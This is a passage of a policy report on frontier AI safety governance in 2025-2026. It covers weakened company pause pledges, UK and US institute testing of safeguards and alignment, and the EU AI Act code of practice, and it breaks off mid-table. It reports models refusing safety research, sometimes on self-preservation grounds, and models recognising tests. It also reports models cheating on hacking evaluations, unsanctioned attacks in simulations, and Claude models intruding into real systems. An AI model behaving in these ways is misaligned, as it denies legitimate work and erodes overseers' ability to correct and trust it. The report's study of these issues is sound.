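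By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that four of those six, all except G42 and Microsoft, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The four cases differ a good deal, though.

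OpenAI kept a written commitment to halt development but loosened it in April 2025. Its first framework, the beta of December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk was still critical after safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, the halt ends once OpenAI has written a standard for Critical safeguards, and OpenAI can relax safeguards in response to a rival's release. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and the company dropped a workstream for finding new categories of risk. The remaining commitment has led only to the partial pause on Astra.

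Google DeepMind's revision of September 2025 added manipulation, misalignment and the company's internal use of models to its framework, which was a real improvement. Elsewhere it became vaguer. Stelling and colleagues compared the text with the previous version, from February 2025:

- The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had been a substantial acceleration, for example a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. It became a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".
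- Three named councils gave way to an "appropriate governance function".
- Google DeepMind could now justify a release partly by how little risk it added to what competitors had already put on the market.

xAI's August 2025 revision moved in the same direction. In the February draft, xAI had committed to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. In the final version, it "may" give vetted outsiders fuller versions of its publications, and it "may" notify the police. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify a document while its internal practice stays the same or improves. But they found no clear justification for several of these changes, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had learned something or was backing away.

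In the framework METR compared, Meta still said it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and nothing could reduce the risk. But a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta's model arguably no longer qualifies once a rival's model can do the same thing.

Anthropic made the most explicit change. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, as GovAI describes it, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe what remains as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

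Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which explains why the company changed its policy, first describes what had worked. The policy had led Anthropic to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it switched on in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. The document then gives three reasons for the change.

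The first reason is that it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models had arrived by the time it ended. The second reason is political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness instead. The third is that a single company may be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not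 possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The third reason is strong. A promise to do the impossible amounts to a promise to stop, and Anthropic evidently believed that stopping while others continued would do little for safety. The first is weaker, because uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is an odd reason to remove the consequence of crossing it. If tests can't settle the question, a company can set an earlier threshold, as the British government had recommended in 2023, and Anthropic had applied its stricter safeguards in doubtful cases.

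The old pledge also had an exception, which its critics sometimes overlook. Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had passed the same threshold, provided it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the American government to regulate. Version 3.0 made this exception the general approach.

Instead of committing to the pause, Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding and grades in public. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a version of the risk report with few or no redactions. Anthropic has since revised the policy further, and METR's *Published company policies* lists it at version 3.4. Outsiders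 will probably learn more about Anthropic's models than before, but they have less basis for predicting what the company will do when it finds a serious risk.

### Did the revisions break the Seoul commitments?

The signatories agreed in Seoul that their approaches "may evolve", provided that they published the changes and the reasons. Anthropic clearly met that condition. Stelling and colleagues, who criticise other companies for unexplained changes, cite Anthropic's revision as proof that a company can explain itself at length. xAI and Google DeepMind were allowed to rewrite their thresholds, but they left readers to find the differences by comparing documents, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to give reasons.

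It is less clear whether the clause covers the promise to halt. It lets the companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" evolve, and the promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so read literally, even that promise may change. A stricter reading is that the paragraphs exist to ensure severe risks are effectively managed, so a company can change its method but can't abandon that outcome. A company that dropped the halt would then have to show that it can still manage a model it doesn't know how to make safe. The literal reading fits the words better, but it leaves the strongest sentence in the Seoul text with almost no force, because any company can withdraw the promise by publishing an explanation.

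Some of the incentives now come from law. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. Such a law makes a company more likely to follow its framework, but also more likely to write one that is easy to comply with. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so its voluntary policy and its legal obligations can now change independently.

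The Future of Life Institute notes that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each company had promised in 2024 to stop by itself, but in 2026 all three set similar conditions, requiring several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms that everyone could verify. None of the three offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide that it was over.

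### New promises in New Delhi

The next summit after Paris, the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, produced new voluntary commitments but did not fix the problems with the earlier ones. Leading frontier developers and several Indian companies promised to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings, and to share anonymised, aggregated statistics on how people use AI to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills.

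Both commitments are useful, and the second is somewhat relevant to safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. But neither covers severe risks, thresholds or the release of dangerous models. The companies weren't asked to account for the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, or to explain why any were missing. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy within days of the summit.

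### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the only Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, are all on METR's list of signatories without a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. Judged only by the Seoul process, Chinese developers have therefore produced no frameworks.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments under a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to use red-teaming to identify severe threats, to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to build internal structures for the security of frontier systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research organisation, found these commitments strikingly similar to the Seoul text. Its researchers thought the similarity could lead to wider agreement at the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the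 Seoul commitments but did not publish the safety frameworks they call for.

Chinese companies also work under binding national rules, so voluntary frameworks serve a different purpose for them. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese law so that they wouldn't mistake a different regulatory system for indifference. The reviewers credited Zhipu with being more open than its Chinese peers and having some means of responding to incidents, and Alibaba with disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave. They attributed both companies' ratings largely to the regulatory environment, and one reviewer called complete deference to government guidance on the most extreme risks "complete passivity".

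That judgement is harsh but has some merit. A company that already answers to a regulator gains little from publishing its own thresholds, and the regulator's rules are enforceable, unlike the Seoul commitments. But foreign governments and customers can't see what the regulator requires of a particular model, and anyone can download the weights of many Chinese models for free. A published framework would be one of the few ways for those users to learn which dangers the developer had looked for before release.

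## Joint research and joint testing by the institutes, 2025 and 2026

While companies were revising their safety frameworks, the British and American governments were changing the job of the institutes that tested the companies' models. In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The institutes' work with developers still grew. In 2024 they had mostly tested one model at a time, shortly before its launch. Over the next two years they worked with the same companies for months at a time on safeguards, alignment and testing methods.

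### New names and new mandates

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute was also to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

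The change was smaller than it sounded. Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The joint tests of 2024 support Hogarth's claim, since none concerned bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in the ministry would deal with bias. Kyle had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He warned in the letter that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, which left room for the institute to do alignment research even with "security" in its name.

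Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research organisation AI Now Institute, worried about the new ties with the military. Khlaaf warned that superficial checks could give AI systems a "clean chit" for defence use before they were ready, and wanted safety evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships". The timing was awkward because the release that announced the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services. However, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) treated the two as separate developments. In the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working closely with the institute.

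The American change, which the US Department of Commerce announced on 3 June 2025, went further. In March 2024 the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had said it was concerned with reducing the risks of models and with watermarking AI-made content, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Under the new mandate, CAISI is the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. The department also told it to look for hidden back doors in rivals' systems, track the adoption of foreign AI and help ensure American dominance of international standards. CAISI therefore tests American companies' models and also defends those companies against foreign regulators.

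Paulo Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a pivot away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards speed and competitiveness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, by contrast, welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). OpenAI later described CAISI as "strengthened under President Trump" and wanted it to lead federal testing of the most advanced systems. CAISI's priorities did change, but it kept testing for biological, chemical and hacking risks, and within weeks of the announcement it was working more closely with OpenAI than before.

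### Testing safeguards again and again

In 2024, NIST described the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as allowing exploratory research as well as tests. The institutes began doing that research in 2025.

In May 2025 UK AISI started testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out computer tasks for its user, in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off individual protections so that testers could examine the rest. This was most of what UK AISI had asked developers for in 2024, though OpenAI does not mention an interface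 for giving models extra training.

UK AISI supplied specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems. They met OpenAI's staff about once a week and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product, its enforcement or the training of its filters, and the institute then tested again.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later tested the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker impersonate a user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker and learned otherwise only by continuing to work on them. A tester close to a launch date might not have had time to do that.

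Anthropic worked with the two institutes in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they tested successive versions of the filters that protect Claude, including before the releases of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them models at every level of protection, from none to full, and shared the design of its safeguards, known weaknesses, and live scores from the filters. The teams were in touch every day at critical times. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response to one weakness, because fixing that fault alone would have left similar ones open.

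According to OpenAI, UK AISI thinks the company's safeguards became substantially stronger during this work. By the end, finding a general way around the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably notice and ban anyone who tried. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no before-and-after figures.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their accounts of the institutes' tests on 12 September 2025. The institutes added very little. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* thanks the companies for access and refers readers to their websites for the findings, as does NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The companies therefore wrote the public record of tests that two governments had run on their systems. Leaving out detail is reasonable, since an exact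 description of a weakness would help attackers, but readers cannot know whether the institutes would have written a less flattering summary. The practice continued in 2026, when Anthropic reported UK AISI's hacking tests of Claude Opus 5 in its own system card.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

UK AISI's own staff wrote up its alignment evaluations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, along with Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. UK AISI had summarised the results for the three Anthropic models in *Investigating models for misalignment* in November 2025.

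The researchers were worried about an AI assistant inside a frontier company that quietly spoils safety research, for example by corrupting the training data of the next model. They cast each model as a research assistant at Anthropic and asked it to help monitor or change an AI model. They varied four things:

- the purpose of the research, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself or, for comparison, improving its mathematics
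- the task, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the model to be changed was the assistant itself
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user

A second AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran the simulation. It played the user and made up the output of every tool. If the assistant refused or became suspicious, the second model could go back to an earlier point and try another approach.

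A simulation like this is only useful if the model behaves as it would in real work, so the researchers checked how realistic theirs was. They took everyday tasks from records of their colleagues' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, ran them through the simulation, and asked the models which records came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognize as tests, partly because they were more sensitive than ordinary work. When the models could reason first, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%.

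The study found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged a small number of cases, and the researchers judged the ones they reviewed to be false alarms. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, sometimes on the grounds that self-preservation can be legitimate or that humans should approve any changes to the models' own training. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the tests, when it declined to format some text for the study because the text described the scenarios. Open refusals are far less dangerous than sabotage because people can see them, but they would still be a nuisance for a safety team that relies on AI assistants.

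Anthropic had given the testers the unreleased snapshot and the full written reasoning of its models. They didn't have the full reasoning for GPT-5, which weakens one result. They never saw GPT-5 mention being in a test, but it may have done so in reasoning they couldn't read.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation of these tests is that a model could pass all of them if it sabotages research only when it is confident of escaping notice. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that it has since improved the tests and applied them to pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Testing before release can still miss serious misalignment. After Claude models broke into real computer systems in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its own pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

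Souly and colleagues do not mention Anthropic having any right to approve their text, which includes things a company might have preferred to leave out, such as the refusals.

### Agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Britain made two agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025. The broader one is with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that houses UK AISI. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and more information about their capabilities, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The memorandum lasts 36 months, is not legally binding and involves no financial commitments. It also covers plans for one version of Gemini for government departments and another for schools in England.

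The other agreement, with UK AISI itself, concerns research. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that Google DeepMind will share models, data and ideas, and that the partners will publish together. They name three subjects: how to monitor a model's "chain of thought" (the steps it writes down on the way to an answer), how a chatbot can harm a person's wellbeing while following instructions correctly, and how AI affects work. The partners will study the last by simulating real-world tasks and having experts score them. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only the first and third as initial areas.

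Kahn (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government focused on science* that both sides contribute staff and research resources. The partners promise joint publications in their announcements, but neither explains who would decide if the institute wanted to publish a result and the company objected.

Microsoft made agreements with both institutes in May 2026, described in its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. With CAISI it will develop shared datasets and procedures for reproducible attacks on AI systems. With UK AISI it will study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. Microsoft offers its experience of running AI products on a very large scale, and the governments offer expertise in national security. On publication,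 Microsoft promises only to "share what we learn". UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* announces the same research and adds no terms.

### Paying for other people's research

Companies also give money to the Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI set up in July 2025. It started with more than £15 million for outside researchers who study how to keep AI systems under human control. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian institutes, and several foundations.

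The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of them and helped the applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received funding. One funded group of economists, led from Yale and MIT, is studying which rules and incentives would keep advanced AI systems in check, and two Stanford researchers are trying to make the results of training easier to predict. Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, whom the Alignment Project also lists among the expert advisers who guide its research focus. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but a public fund ought to explain it.

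OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant does not influence the selection and only pays for more projects that have already passed review. This is believable, because OpenAI joined late in the round. Earlier funders may have had more say, since a grants listing by fundsforNGOs described a final stage in which each funder scored applications by its own criteria. The grant holders do the research themselves, so they presumably decide what to publish.

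In February 2026 UK AISI said that applications for a second funding round of The Alignment Project would open that summer, but the project's website later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

### What the Network does

Most governments can't negotiate with OpenAI or Google DeepMind as Britain does, but the Network lets some of them take part in work on testing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The Network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and had its present name, which also drops the word "safety", by February 2026.

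Members have tested models in three joint exercises. The third, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents and covered subjects including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, according to UK AISI. It aimed to improve methods for testing agents. The British and American tests of 2024 had shown that an agent's scores depend on its tools as well as on the model.

In July 2026 the Network completed its first best-practice guidance and met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor the user. It covers defining a test's purpose, choosing suitable benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, keeping records, and finding faults.

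The guidance addresses real failures. UK AISI has shown that an agent's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power, so two institutes with different limits could honestly report different results for the same model. In July 2026 UK AISI also reported that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. A tester who kept only the final scores, with no log of the model's actions, could mistake cheating for skill. The guidance is for testers, though, and does not help them get access to a model.

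Three members also published papers on questions that the Network had left open.

| Institute | Question | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | How should evaluators test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it? | Build realistic test conditions, and judge how the system reached a result as well as the result itself |
| Canada | What should evaluators share? | As much as possible about aims and methods, while holding back dangerous data and ways round safeguards |
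| France | What should come first when time, staff and access are short? | Decide which decision the test will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper if they show something |

The Canadian answer is relevant to the safeguard tests of 2025. It would let testers publish their aims and methods without helping attackers, and the testers would choose what to leave out. The Network plans to work next on further guidance, particularly on agents.

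### How other institutes deal with developers

Outside Britain and the United States, much of the institutes' contact with developers happens through shared projects. Microsoft reports that it is working with institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore through MLCommons, a non-profit that makes testing tools. They are extending the AILuminate safety benchmarks to more languages and cultures and to material other than text. This suits countries whose people mostly use models built elsewhere, because a developer in California may not notice that a safeguard fails in Korean. But these benchmarks do not give governments access to new models before release.

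Canada's and Australia's institutes fund the Alignment Project alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026) reports that Australia's institute also signed an agreement with UK AISI in May 2026 to jointly track developments in frontier AI, including its use in cyber-attacks and defence. Germany, which belongs to the Network only through the European Union, issued a joint statement with Britain the following month. For a small institute, an agreement with UK AISI is probably the easiest way to learn about models it has no chance of testing before release. The European Union is in a stronger position because it can rely on the AI Act.

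### Tests that need nobody's permission

Institutes can also test models whose weights are public. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking.

Testing a downloaded model avoids several difficulties the institutes had in 2024, because they can run it on their own computers for as long as they like, keep their questions from the developer, and retrain it themselves.

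Institutes that test an open-weight model only after its release lose the chance to change anything beforehand. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them, and a repaired version protects only the people who switch to it. The testers also lack the developer's advice on how to get the model's best performance, so a poor score is a little less reliable.

These tests can still give governments useful warning. In a separate study of hacking skills, UK AISI found that two recent open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the pattern holds, a government that learns of a dangerous skill in a closed model has roughly half a year before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

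CAISI's findings about Chinese models deserve some caution because its mandate includes assessing international AI competition, and an American agency has an interest in reporting that a Chinese model is behind. British co-authorship of the Kimi K3 assessment is a partial check on this, and UK AISI's finding that the gap is shrinking does not flatter American companies.

### The independence objection

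The more an institute works with a company, the harder it may be to report problems with the company's models. Khlaaf's demand that evaluations be kept apart from industry partnerships came before most of these agreements, which have made the question more pressing. When Google DeepMind signed its research agreement, Kahn asked whether UK AISI would stay objective in testing its new partner's models. William Isaac, a principal scientist at the company, didn't answer directly but called the research "a separate kind of relationship" from the partners' other dealings. He said the work would concern future questions rather than present models, neither side would pay the other, and the partners would publish the results for public review.

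These are decent replies to the crude charge that companies are buying good reports, but they do less to address subtler pressures. Companies grant access voluntarily, so an institute that offends a partner can lose that partner's models, data and staff collaboration all at once. The ministry that oversees the institute also has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the company. DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind covers both priority access for UK AISI and Gemini for government departments, and Kahn notes that Google had also promised to invest £5 billion in Britain. DSIT and Google DeepMind agreed that the memorandum would neither help nor harm the company in competing for contracts, but they included no such protection for the institute's test reports.

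Partnership can also affect the tests. UK AISI built its alignment evaluation on Petri, a tool Anthropic had released, and used an Anthropic model to run the simulation. These choices were reasonable because Petri is open to everyone, and the researchers rebuilt much of the set-up and chose the model that did best in early trials. However, an Anthropic model is poorly suited to finding any blind spot that Anthropic's models share.

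The institutes' defenders argue that independence is of little use to a tester without access. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes CAISI's director, Chris Fall, as saying that the new company agreements "help us scale our work in the public interest". The record on safeguards supports the case for access, since OpenAI acknowledges that UK AISI found some failures that would have been much harder for an attacker without its inside knowledge to find.

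UK AISI has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to its partners. In October 2025 it reported with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that corrupting a model through its training data may be easier than researchers had believed. In September 2026, seven months after announcing £5.6 million from OpenAI for the Alignment Project, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An institute under OpenAI's influence would have had reason to withhold that result. These two cases are evidence that partnership has not silenced UK AISI, though they can't rule out that it has withheld other findings.

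The objection is strongest where the company controls what is reported, as it did with the safeguard tests. The companies and institutes could address much of it by publishing their agreements and including in them the institute's right to release its conclusions, without the dangerous details, even if the company does not consent.

Partnership with a developer has not guaranteed an institute early access to its models either. In September 2026, Anthropic released its new Claude Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to UK AISI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A year earlier, Anthropic had described how much government testers gained from seeing its systems early.

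## The European Union's binding duties, 2025 and 2026

UK AISI had no legal means to object when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without the institute's tests. By contrast, the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model, order the developer to withdraw it, and fine the developer. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce took effect.

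### What every developer of a general-purpose model must do

The AI Act calls a developer a "provider". A model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications), according to a Commission notice reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page of its online edition of the Act, lists four duties for all such developers:

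- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do
- have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which copyright owners opt out of having their work mined for data
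- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template

Only the summary has to be public. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence and publish its weights and design are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, so developers of open-weight frontier models have the same duties as developers of closed ones.

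A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The representative checks compliance, keeps copies of the documentation and deals with the authorities.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act's duties can apply to a company that uses a model only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service it provides to others or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases.

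### How the 10^25 threshold works

The Act's extra duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which the law defines as models with "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure and harder to predict, the law presumes under the European Commission's *Article 51* that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total.

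A developer can calculate a training run's total compute before the run starts by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in three months, which is three times the threshold.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of knowing that it will. It can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands if the Commission finds the argument too weak. *Article 52* also allows the Commission to classify a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A developer with new reasons can ask for a review of such a decision after six months.

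Computing power is a crude measure of danger, and it can miss a small model trained for a dangerous task. The Commission can close this gap by classifying smaller models, but only if it hears about them. A fixed threshold also catches more companies every year as chips improve, including some whose models are far from the frontier. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026.

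Developers above the threshold must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models and the supporting infrastructure against attack. The first three are also common requests in the voluntary texts, but a legal duty to report incidents was new for most of these companies.

### The code of practice: framework, tiers and model report

The Act gives little detail on how to do all this. The detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* of July 2025, which independent experts wrote in three chapters. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments and applies only to models with systemic risk. Following the code is not conclusive proof that a company has obeyed the Act.

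A signatory starts by writing a safety framework. The framework must define tiers, the code's word for thresholds, for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. The signatory can add other risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The signatory must also estimate in the framework when it will build a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached.

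The company decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must include a safety margin because its tests may underestimate the model's capabilities, its safeguards may fail, and the model may improve after the assessment. It can develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then assess the risks again.

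The signatory must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also review the framework at least once a year, including any failures to follow it.

The second main document is the model report, which the company must give the AI Office by the day of release. The company must justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable and say what would make that judgement no longer hold. The report must include the results of every relevant test, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. This rule is sensible because faults can be missed if only scores are reported, and random selection stops a company from sending only flattering examples.

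The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim version immediately. A company must update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a stronger one is due within a month.

### When outside evaluators are required

Under the code, independent external evaluators must test a model before release, in addition to the company's own staff. There are two exceptions.

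A company can skip outside testing for a risk if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference that would make it more dangerous. This exception mostly helps companies that release a smaller version of an existing model.

The other exception covers a company that looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It must have started searching early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and it must treat the missing tests as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company could abuse this by searching half-heartedly, though it would have to justify the result to the AI Office.

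Evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company, which must be unable to control their conclusions. Evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and enough time. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most tests, which is probably longer than the institutes had for their first joint test in 2024.

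After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow a few basic rules. It also may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. Government testers had no published protection of this kind in 2025.

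### Deadlines after an incident

A signatory must send the AI Office a first report within a set number of days after it learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in a serious incident.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
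| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The deadlines are demanding, but they depend on what the company knows, so a developer that doesn't notice what its agents are doing misses no deadline and has some incentive not to look. To counter this, the code requires companies to monitor their models after release and check outside sources, including police and media reports.

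Signatories must also protect unreleased model weights against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Defending against such a group is far easier than keeping out the best state hackers. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

### Who signed and who refused

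The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral AI, and these eight also made the Seoul commitments. Most of the others are smaller European firms, such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It complained that the code's copyright provisions were an overreach and that other parts would harm innovation. It must therefore show by some other adequate means that it meets the Act's rules on documentation and copyright.

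Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. His second claim has some merit, since the Act allows internal testing where the code normally requires outside evaluators. But Meta gains less freedom than its refusal suggests. It must still comply with the Act, and it has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate instead of relying on one the Commission has already approved.

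No Chinese developer is on the list.

### A worked example

Suppose a Canadian company that has signed the code decides on Monday 4 January 2027 to train a model using 3 × 10^25 operations. It trains the model from February to April and offers it in Europe on Thursday 1 July. The dates below ignore public holidays.

| Date | What the company does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Approves the training run, and so knows that the model will pass 10^25 operations | |
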